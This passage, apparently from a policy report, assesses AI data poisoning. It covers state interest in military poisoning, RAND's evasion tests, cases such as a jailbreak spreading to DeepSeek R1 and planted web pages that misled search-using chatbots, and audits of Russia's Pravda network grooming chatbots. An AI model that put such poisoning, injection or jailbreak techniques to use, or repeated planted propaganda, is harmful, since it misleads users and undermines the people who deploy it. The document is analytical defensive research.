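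Other Chinese writing gives more attention to battlefield deception. A January 2026 *People's Daily* article, which Chinascope summarises, recommends AI-generated decoys among other electronic warfare measures. Decoys can make an opponent waste firepower while the real forces exploit gaps in its defences.

The American evidence is mainly proposals. The Blaze's opinion article *US must develop countermeasures against Chinese AI* urges the United States to adopt a doctrine for blunting Chinese AI. The first of the four methods it lists is "polluting" large language models, and another is disrupting the computers with radio-frequency weapons. Neither this article nor Conti's describes an existing programme. DARPA's SABER programme is official, but its team of attackers will test American systems.

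The United States would have plenty of targets. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA was looking for AI in every domain of warfare. Its requests included decision-support systems, better sensors and software that combines data from several sources, which are the kinds of system that Conti wants to poison.

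The best-documented Russian activity is the Pravda network's mass publication of propaganda that chatbots may absorb or cite. This is evidence of Russian interest in public chatbots, but not of a programme against military AI.

Doctrine and advocacy therefore show that some people in both the Chinese and American armed forces see poisoning as a usable weapon. An order, a budget or an operation traced to its source would be much stronger evidence of intent. But an American covert action would be secret, so the lack of a published programme is weak evidence that none exists.

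### RAND's evidence for cheaper methods

The best evidence that a state would choose a method other than poisoning comes from a study of evasion attacks. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND Corporation report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out, and cheaper, more practical methods often work better. Lohn, who had warned about poisoned datasets the year before, was part of the team.

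In the team's scenario, American forces look for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. AI sorts through the data, and the enemy tries to make it miss the asset.

The team drove a Jeep through desert and dense vegetation while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed colourful patches to hide the Jeep from three object detectors, with full knowledge of how the detectors worked. In a digital test, the patches cut detection rates to nearly zero. Printed patches also interfered with detection at low altitude, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

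They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would not hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still spot the vehicle once every

$$\frac{1}{30\times 0.01}\approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}$$

on average, which is often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as the team acknowledges. Frames filmed a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a vehicle in one will probably miss it in the next, and the real gaps could be much longer.

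The team found a similar result with radar. When they simulated vehicles fitted with small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots, a standard detection score fell from 57 to 32. It recovered to 56 after they retrained the detector on images with reflectors. The reflectors might also draw attention to whatever the enemy was trying to hide.

The most direct comparison of sophisticated and simple methods used voice recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, and software had to match each recording to its speaker.

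| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise, nearly inaudible | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Static and a lower sampling rate worked better than the computed noise, although both are much simpler. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because other researchers had designed that noise to fool transcription software, not software that identifies speakers. But the noise also had an advantage, because it was added digitally. When the team played recordings with the noise into a microphone and sent them by radio, the attack failed.

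Zhang and colleagues studied only concealment, not decoys meant to cause false alarms, and they did not test attacks delivered by hacking. They warned that their success rates applied only to the models they tested and that the field was changing fast.

### What carries over to poisoning

Some of RAND's objections apply equally to a backdoor with a painted trigger. The enemy's camera must be able to see the trigger, whatever the distance and angle. A poisoner has an advantage here, because the trigger can be a plain mark instead of an intricate pattern that blurs at a distance. But a backdoor in the camera's software wouldn't fool a radar.

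A second sensor helps only if the software combines the evidence properly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified the woman at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movements that it needed to predict her path.

RAND points out that an attacker who can alter data inside a military network could also do more destructive things. This argument doesn't apply to someone who poisons public data, for example by buying lapsed domains, because they don't need to break into a network.

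Poisoning tends to be easiest for a state on the open web, but its effects are also least predictable there. Someone inside a military laboratory can target the poisoning much more precisely but usually has other options that are at least as good.

A supplier is the main exception. A company that sells a model to a foreign ministry has full control over its training, and may have no other access to the closed network where the ministry installs it. A backdoor would then be more attractive than hacking. But if anyone discovered it, the company would lose its customers, and its government might lose other opportunities to sell abroad. An intruder who wants to weaken a system quietly for years might also prefer poisoning, since deleting files would reveal the break-in at once.

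Timing is another disadvantage of poisoning. An army can put out decoys on the morning of an attack, but it must poison training data before the developer trains the model, perhaps years before a war that may never happen. The developer may replace the model in the meantime. On the other hand, a backdoor can survive some kinds of retraining, whereas an evasion attack often works only until the defender notices it and retrains the model on examples of it, as happened with RAND's radar reflectors.

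Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, partly because states have already sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They argue that the main restraint is the risk of being identified, which would damage diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. Poisoning weakens that restraint because corrupted examples are hard to trace to whoever supplied them.

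They also expected the motive for sabotage to grow as AI became more important to weapons, and that may already be happening. The US uses Maven, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. The more a military relies on such tools, the more a rival gains by corrupting them, though it gains just as much by jamming them or cutting their power. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, produced with NATO's chief scientist's office, describes how an enemy could attack data, algorithms and computing power by cyber, physical and electromagnetic means.

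### Known cases

People have deliberately fed bad data to real AI systems, but the known cases involve pranksters, spammers, researchers and protesters. Several cases that writers call data poisoning are something else.

| Case | Who was responsible | Highest grade of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Behaviour changed | Tay only repeated some of the abuse |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Spammers | Planted in real data | Effect on the filter unclear |
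| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | A jailbreak researcher | Behaviour changed, if the account is right | No inspection of the training data |
| Qwen 2.5-Max, 2025 | The same researcher | Behaviour changed, through web search | Not training-data poisoning |
| Hot-dog article, 2026 | A journalist | Behaviour changed, through web search | Not training-data poisoning |
| Malicious files on model-sharing sites | Mostly unidentified attackers | None for poisoning | Often ordinary malware |
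| Protest poisoning, 2026 | Opponents of AI | Planted in real data | No measured effect on a commercial model |

#### Tay and the spam filter

Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter. Within a day of its release, abusive users had got it to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Stuart Millar, an engineer at the security firm Rapid7, describes this as a case of poisoned training data. That is only partly right, because Tay would also repeat whatever a user told it to, and such a post doesn't show that the model had learned anything.

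Spammers are a clearer example of attackers who chose poisoning for gain. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on preventing abuse, wrote in 2018 that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail to mislead Gmail's filter. Google had seen at least four large attempts between late 2017 and early 2018.

Poisoning suited the spammers because Gmail's users supply some of the filter's training data, so anyone with enough accounts could contribute without breaking into anything. Spammers could also check the result the same day by sending more spam. A state that wants to poison a rival's tank detector normally has neither advantage.

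#### DeepSeek and Qwen

Banerjee and Aarne cite DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that attacks on the integrity of AI are already happening outside the laboratory. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe the case first-hand in *Poison in the Pipeline*. Pliny keeps a public collection of prompts, called jailbreaks, for getting past the safety rules of more than 25 models. In January 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt asked it to look into Pliny's work and free itself in the same way. R1 was not using a live internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that it must have learned from the collection during training.

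They also cite the timing as support. In July 2024, AI practitioner Dominick Romano predicted that planted text would take about six months to appear in new models, because developers collect data and retrain at intervals.

The lack of an internet connection is a good reason to rule out web search, but it doesn't show that the collection caused the behaviour. Neither Figueroa nor Pliny inspected DeepSeek's training data. R1 could have learned who Pliny was from news articles and social media, and a model with weak safety rules might comply with many such requests. The account doesn't report the simple control of repeating the request with an invented jailbreaker's name. If R1 refused that request but obeyed the one about Pliny, the case for poisoning would be much stronger, although it still wouldn't show which pages R1 had learned from.

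Pliny did something similar to another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, at about the same time. An 11-word prompt led it to produce obscene song lyrics, but this time Pliny said openly that the attack used the model's search tool to find text planted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, a security company, told The Stack that he would call this indirect prompt injection, and that it would become data poisoning if a model learned from the same pages. Kevin Breen of Immersive Labs, another security company, expected attackers to find it much easier to poison the outside sources a model consults than to break into Google's or OpenAI's training data.

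A journalist's 2026 experiment shows how little work that can take. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on a web page that falsely ranked its author as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, since developers don't collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day.

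A state that wants to mislead users of a public chatbot can plant web pages for the chatbot's search to find, which is faster and more predictable than corrupting its training. The attacker can ask the chatbot a question, see whether the planted page appears, and rewrite the page if it doesn't. Training-data poisoning becomes more attractive when the target has no web search, as on a closed military network, or when the attacker wants the effect to last after the page is gone.

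#### Malware in AI software

The attackers behind most of the malicious models that investigators found on Hugging Face chose to hide code in them instead of poisoning their training data. The code works without the model having to learn anything.

Smith and Ingram describe another such attack, from late 2022, on users of test versions of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. Attackers gave a package the same name as a genuine PyTorch component, "torchtriton", and uploaded it to a public software library. Because of a quirk in the installation program, users received the fake package instead of the real one. The fake package collected usernames, network addresses and files from their computers.

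Both attacks reached people who build AI, and that access would have been a good starting point for poisoning their models. The attackers used it for conventional hacking instead, as expected if RAND's argument is right. But thieves want something they can use or sell, while an intelligence service may be willing to wait years for a result, so their choice is only moderate evidence about what a state would do.

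#### Protest poisoning

Some opponents of AI poison data openly. Futurism reports that a project called Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, tries to get technology companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted training data. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they may know a lot about how those companies choose and filter their data.

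Other tools have narrower aims. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes Iocaine, which generates nonsense for the automated programs that copy websites. Its makers hope to make copying too expensive to be worthwhile, so it could succeed without changing any model's behaviour. Artists use another tool, Nightshade, to alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that make it harder for an AI model to learn from them.

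None of these projects has published a measured effect on a leading commercial model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter and clean their data, which makes their models much harder to poison than the protesters' plans suggest. It describes specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies as more attractive targets, because they often learn from narrower data and undergo fewer security checks.

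Protest poisoning shows that people will try to corrupt training data without being paid and with little prospect of seeing the result. But the protesters have an easier goal than most states would, because they want AI in general to become less reliable, so any damage to any model counts as a success. A state would usually want a particular rival's system to fail in a particular way, without harming its own systems.

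### What the absence of military cases shows

No confirmed case of an adversary poisoning a military AI system has been made public. Sceptics can reasonably ask why nobody has caught a state doing it if poisoning is as cheap and effective as those who warn about it suggest. Those who take the threat seriously can reply that a successful operation would stay hidden.

How much the silence counts depends on how likely an operation is to become public. Somebody must notice that the system has failed, recognise poisoning as the cause, and then disclose it. If *d* is the chance that all three happen, and operations come to light independently of one another, the chance of hearing nothing after *n* operations is

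$$(1-d)^n$$

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, *d* is 12.5% if each of the three steps has a 50% chance, and 0.8% if each has a 20% chance.

| Number of operations | Chance of silence if *d* is 12.5% | Chance of silence if *d* is 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99% |
| 5 | 51% | 96% |
| 20 | 7% | 85% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 67% |

The absence of reported poisoning operations is therefore weak evidence against a handful having occurred, at either rate. It is strong evidence against dozens only if each had a fair chance of becoming public. It can never be evidence that poisoning has occurred, because an absence of reports is at least as likely if nobody has tried.

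There are good reasons to think *d* is low for military systems. As the detection research showed, a backdoor may pass ordinary tests, and a single failure in use looks much like a normal mistake. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office based on five scenarios, found that it would be difficult to tell an attack from a malfunction and to identify who was responsible. It also found that even a perceived vulnerability could damage the credibility of Britain's defences among allies and adversaries. A ministry that discovered poisoning would therefore have a reason to keep quiet beyond the usual secrecy.

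Past sabotage is an imperfect guide to how often data poisoning would become public. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, became known in 2010 after it spread to computers elsewhere and outside researchers obtained a copy. They could then analyse the code to work out its purpose. Nobody outside the government concerned can examine a classified target detector in this way, and a poisoned detector contains no separate malicious code to find.

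But military failures involving AI sometimes become public quickly. News of the near-boarding of the Chinese ship and of the outdated database entry behind the strike in Minab came out in the same year as the events. No one has reported evidence of poisoning in either case. These failures were conspicuous, though, because they had obvious victims or diplomatic risks. A detector that missed a few more tanks than usual would attract much less attention.

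The period without a known harmful case has also been short. Armed forces have relied heavily on AI for targeting for only a few years, and mostly against opponents with less capable intelligence services than China's or Russia's. A state that had planted a backdoor for use in a major war would have had little reason to activate it yet. The lack of harmful cases so far would then be only weak evidence that backdoors don't exist, though it is still evidence that they are not used often.

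The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against poisoning where outsiders can inspect the data or models. Carlini's team searched large public image datasets for malicious changes and found none, and researchers who tried TrojAI's methods on public models found no coordinated attacks. Both groups checked only part of the material with imperfect tools, but searches like these would have had some chance of finding large-scale poisoning of public data by states.

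RAND recommends formal reviews after significant incidents to establish what caused them. If governments carried out these reviews consistently and shared the results with allies, a lack of reported poisoning would be much better evidence that none had occurred than it is now. The reviews would also guard against mistaking an ordinary malfunction for an attack. In a crisis, a government that already expects its rivals to poison its AI could make that mistake and retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

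## The Pravda network and what chatbots absorbed from it

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has poisoned a military AI system, but Russian propagandists may be trying to poison public chatbots. The best-documented suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes millions of pro-Kremlin articles but has very few readers. Researchers suspect that the articles are intended for language models, which could absorb them in training or cite them after a search. They call flooding the web for this purpose LLM grooming. There is much stronger evidence that chatbots cite the network than that any model has learned from it.

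### Millions of articles and few readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 as part of a larger group that it named Portal Kombat. The agency traced the sites to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, started out in web development and search-engine optimisation, according to the Czech news report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* from Centrum.cz. The European Union sanctioned Shevchenko in July 2025.

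Software copies material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels, translates it, and posts it on sites that carry no original journalism and are aimed at particular countries, languages, organisations or leaders.

The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. Its researchers counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213.4 per site, and scaled that up to the whole network. The estimate is rough because the Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and a different ten sites could easily have given a figure half as large or much larger. The researchers think they underestimated, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including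 one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in two days. But the count includes many copies of the same article, so the number of distinct stories is far smaller.

Output may have fallen since then, at least in German. Centrum.cz reports that the German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on the German site over three years, or roughly 730 a day. In June 2026 the site averaged about 100 a day.

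Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The American Sunlight Project found that the site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. By comparison, the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, gets an estimated 14.4 million visits a month.

### Whether the sites were built for machines

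The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience is automated systems. The sites had no search function, pictures and text overlapped, and scrolling sometimes failed. Translation errors such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries were left uncorrected. The operators made little visible effort to attract human readers, although Russian propagandists have spent heavily to reach people elsewhere. But they did work on search-engine optimisation, which makes pages easier for software to find and rank.

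This is good evidence that the operators want software to find their pages, but that software could be an ordinary search engine. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests two other motives, either of which could coexist with grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people, news sites and Wikipedia editors come across their claims. They may also want the same claim to appear in many apparently separate places, because people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly.

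A more mundane explanation is that a contractor built cheap automated sites without caring whether they were pleasant to read. The contractor could still impress whoever pays for the sites by reporting millions of articles. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

The network's age is weak evidence of its purpose. The American Sunlight Project argues that the operators created the network in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but elsewhere in the same document it dates the founding to early 2022. Other researchers give April 2022. The dates probably refer to different parts of the network, since Shevchenko launched 41 related domains between April and December 2022. If so, the operators were already running this kind of site before chatbots became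 popular, and may simply have expanded a method they knew.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, openly told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But he is best known for a separate set of fake local news sites, and it is unclear whether he has any role in the Pravda network.

The best documentary evidence of intent comes from another operation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. One plan, aimed at Germany, reported that 200,000 web pages had been created and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Most of the files lack the agency's logo, but Bloomberg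 confirmed from domain records that 42 websites shown in screenshots had existed, according to a Ukrainian translation of the story (*Bloomberg*, published by Головне в Україні).

The files make it much more plausible that the Pravda network's operators have the same aim. They don't prove it, because nobody has published a comparable plan from TigerWeb. "Training" may also be a loose word for getting chatbots to find the pages in a search.

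### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

The claim that the network had succeeded spread widely in March 2025, when NewsGuard published *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, its analysts asked a neutral question, then a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and finally made a "malign" request designed to produce misinformation. Some of the malign requests included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards.

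Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims. NewsGuard's test doesn't support its statement that 3.6 million Russian propaganda articles were now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, since the chatbots cited only 92 different articles.

Alyukov and colleagues ran a smaller test the following month and got a very different result. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

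Much of the gap comes from the malign requests, which Alyukov's team did not use. NewsGuard later told Deutsche Welle that chatbots gave wrong answers to the other two styles of prompt, neutral and leading questions, in about 16% of all cases (Walter and Muros, 2025, *Fact check*). If that means 16% of the 300 answers to those questions, chatbots repeated the claims in 48 of them and in 103 of the 150 answers to malign requests. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, the numbers are 72 and 79. Either way, malign requests produced more than half of the repetitions, although they made up a third of the test.

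Malign requests test whether a propagandist can get a chatbot to write propaganda. That matters, but writing propaganda on request is different from misleading someone who wants to know the truth, and a chatbot could do it without having seen a Pravda article.

Leading questions probably also widened the gap. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim, and many of their answers cited Pravda articles. Alyukov's team asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and no chatbot cited the Pravda network.

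The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov's team counted only answers that confirmed the claim. His team accuses NewsGuard of lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and claims that they flagged as disinformation. That is only partly fair, because under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation is a successful refutation.

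Wording and scoring may not explain all of the difference between the two studies' results. Both teams asked, in identical words, whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested answered yes, citing Pravda articles. In the later study, only Grok cited the network on this question, in six of its eight answers. The teams tested different sets of chatbots, and more fact-checks of the story may have been online by April.

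The 33% figure may also have little to do with this network. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard had found almost the same rate, 31.75%, in July 2024 with claims from a different Russian operation, Storm-1516.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that few reliable pages cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find little except propaganda. The pattern of citations in their study fits this explanation well.

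| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's list | Did a Ukrainian defence official steal $46 million? | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 |

The overall rate was 8%, but the risk varied widely by chatbot and question. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations. On three questions it cited the network in all eight of its answers, so someone who asked it about one of those subjects would almost certainly have seen a Pravda link. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network, and someone who asked any of the chatbots about NATO troops would probably not have seen a link to it.

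Citations to Pravda also don't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never cited a Pravda site. It may have relied on other websites, its training data, or guesswork.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that their results reflect "information gaps, not manipulation", but both explanations could be true. A data void explains why a chatbot uses a bad source, and grooming could explain why that source is there. The researchers argue against grooming on the grounds that the network copies everything its sources publish, whereas an operation aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. That argument isn't very strong, because a network that automatically republishes everything will fill many voids without targeting them.

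Propagandists can also create a void by inventing an event, since no reliable outlet will have written about something that didn't happen. Schneier reports that the journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship misled ChatGPT and Google's chatbot this way, but not Claude. The study by Alyukov's team therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the Pravda network had not displaced good sources on well-covered subjects. It can't show whether grooming had affected training, because all four chatbots could search the web.

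### Audits from 2026

Newer audits generally support the view that results depend largely on which questions are asked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the US public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026, without malign requests. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots correctly refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time.

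Unlike the earlier audits, NPR also checked whether the first page of ordinary search results offered any relevant link that did not simply repeat the falsehood. Chatbots left the claims unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be less exposed to state propaganda. Google objected that such questions are rare and not representative of normal use.

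The think tank Demos studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it as a sham human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the researchers tested five models in English, French and German on 50 claims from the group's articles. The models treated the group's material favourably in 16.6% of answers. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without revealing that the group was under sanctions, and in 52% they rejected or refuted the claims in some way.

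The operation had set up its pages for machines to read. Miller (2026), who led the study, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 98% of the pages Demos checked allowed AI crawlers to take unlimited text. Miller calls the attack a manipulation of what models retrieve, not of their training data. The study's main weakness is its choice of models. OpenAI said that Demos had tested a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired, and Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model Demos used from its own finished product.

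The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an audit that deliberately used questions about data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. An answer could count as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

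| Audit | What the auditors asked about | How they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 claims spread by the Pravda network | Neutral, leading and malign | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 Kremlin claims, some widely debunked | Yes-or-no questions | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 15 recent claims from three states | Neutral and leading | About 25% did not clearly refute the claim |
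| Miller and Demos colleagues | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Prompts in three languages | 16.6% favoured the group's material |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Questions built from data voids | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% and 34% presented it as true |

These percentages can't show whether chatbots are improving, because the auditors used different claims, models and definitions of failure.

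Google's objection that few people ask such questions is reasonable for the general public but weaker for intelligence work. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which a military analyst might want to know. Asked eight times, Mistral sometimes answered that it had, sometimes reported a Russian claim, and sometimes answered that there was no evidence of it. An analyst who asked only once would not have seen that the answer varied.

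Blocking known propaganda sites may not solve the problem either. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one answer, down from 30 of 34. But Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is small, but it suggests that the same claims reach chatbots through other sites. A propaganda link beside a false answer therefore doesn't prove that the link caused the answer.

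There is little evidence of how often ordinary users see this material. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 504,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. It combines survey data on who uses chatbots for news with Google search trends and the average number of prompts per visit, then multiplies by 18%, the rate found in another organisation's audit. The paper considers this estimate conservative because it assumes one visit per person per month. But it also assumes that ordinary users ask the kind of questions auditors choose, which is the main uncertainty.

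Web traffic is a more direct sign that chatbots cite the network outside tests. Claude accounted for almost 10% of referrals to the News Pravda site in late 2025, according to 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. The site's audience is so small that these referrals could have come from very few people, some of whom may have been researchers.

### Pravda pages in a public web archive

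None of these audits shows what a model learned in training. The best attempt to find out is *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The lab searched Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training text. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier.

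Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly two billion items. Even if a single release held every one of those pages, they would make up only

$$\frac{40{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.002\%$$

of it. The true share of any one release is probably lower, because the archive collected the pages over many months. The figure also leaves out the network's pages in other languages.

The Pravda network's pages could be a tiny share of the whole archive but a large share of its pages on one subject. If 15 of the 20 archived pages about a village come from the network, a model trained on them would learn mostly the Russian version. This is the strongest reason to worry about the network's effect on training, especially in languages with less text online. But DFRLab did not measure the network's share by subject, so its prediction that these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models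 goes beyond its evidence.

Developers may not have used the network's pages, even though they are in the archive. Developers remove duplicates and filter out text they judge to be poor, and both steps should remove much of the network's material because it posts badly translated copies of the same articles.

### What a Llama model had memorised

DFRLab then looked for propaganda in a trained model, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only pretraining. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. If a model reproduces a long passage almost exactly, it has very probably seen that passage in training.

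They could not test the Pravda network this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. They tested older propaganda instead.

| Material | In Common Crawl | What Llama reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RT article about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost the whole article, word for word |
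| Site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian disinformation campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| Sites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their article text | Nothing |
| Chinese state broadcaster's press release, distributed through Glassbridge | Readable text | Almost the whole release |

The RT result is strong evidence that a leading model absorbed a piece of state propaganda, but much weaker evidence of poisoning, because RT publishes openly for a large human audience and nothing suggests that it wrote this article for language models. A model can also recite a text when given the opening and still refute its claim when asked about it. DFRLab did not test whether the article affected a finished chatbot's answers.

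The Doppelgänger result shows that thousands of archived pages don't guarantee that a model will memorise any of them. It doesn't show that Meta excluded the pages from training, because models generally memorise only a small part of their training text and can pick up a claim without retaining the wording. The Glassbridge sites failed because they load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages.

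Comparing models' answers across languages gives better evidence that a state can influence models through training. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models spoke more favourably of China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and they attribute it to state control of the media, which shapes much of the text available in a language. Such influence depends on controlling a country's press for years, which a network of automated websites cannot do abroad.

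### Why the 250-document result doesn't settle the matter

DFRLab cites the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. It is misleading to infer that 40,000 Pravda pages are 160 times as much poison as an attacker needs, mainly because models learn different things from backdoor documents than from Pravda pages.

The 250 documents all taught one response to a rare trigger, whereas the Pravda pages cover thousands of subjects, and the training data also includes accurate reporting on the important ones. The 250 documents did not go through the filters that Pravda pages must pass. A few false claims may well appear on more than 250 Pravda pages, but many of those pages will be duplicates that developers remove.

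The vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues is a closer comparison because it used false claims without a trigger. Its effect was modest, even though all the misinformation concerned one subject and none of it had to pass a filter. If the Pravda network has had any effect through training, that effect is probably small on well-covered subjects and largest in data voids, where a chatbot's web search is already vulnerable.

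The evidence for retrieval reaches the grade "behaviour changed". One chatbot told NewsGuard that Azov fighters had burned an effigy of Trump "according to an article on Pravda EN", which leaves little doubt about its source. No published case shows that anyone made a different decision because of such an answer.

The evidence on training shows that the Pravda network's pages were planted in real data, but not that a model absorbed them. There is evidence that a model absorbed the RT article, but no sign that RT meant to poison one. DFRLab could repeat its test on Pravda articles if a developer released a large base model trained on text from 2025. A developer could learn more by training two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and asking both about the network's claims with web search turned off.

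## What poisoning could do to an election

The audits of the Pravda network show that planted pages have changed chatbots' answers, but the pages affect an election only if those answers change what voters or officials do. Hershkovitz includes election systems among those that need protection from poisoning, although none of the memorandum's four cases involves one. "Election-related AI" also covers very different kinds of software, some much easier to poison than others.

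| System | Can outsiders change its data? | Who checks the output | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that answer voters | Yes, through web pages | Usually only the voter | A missed deadline, or a false belief about a candidate |
| Platforms' content filters | Possibly, through posts and user reports | Platform staff, perhaps too late | True posts disappear or false ones stay up |
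| Signature-checking software | Hardly | Election staff | Staff question a valid ballot or accept a forged one |
| Software that matches voter records | Hardly | Election staff | Staff wrongly treat a voter as ineligible |
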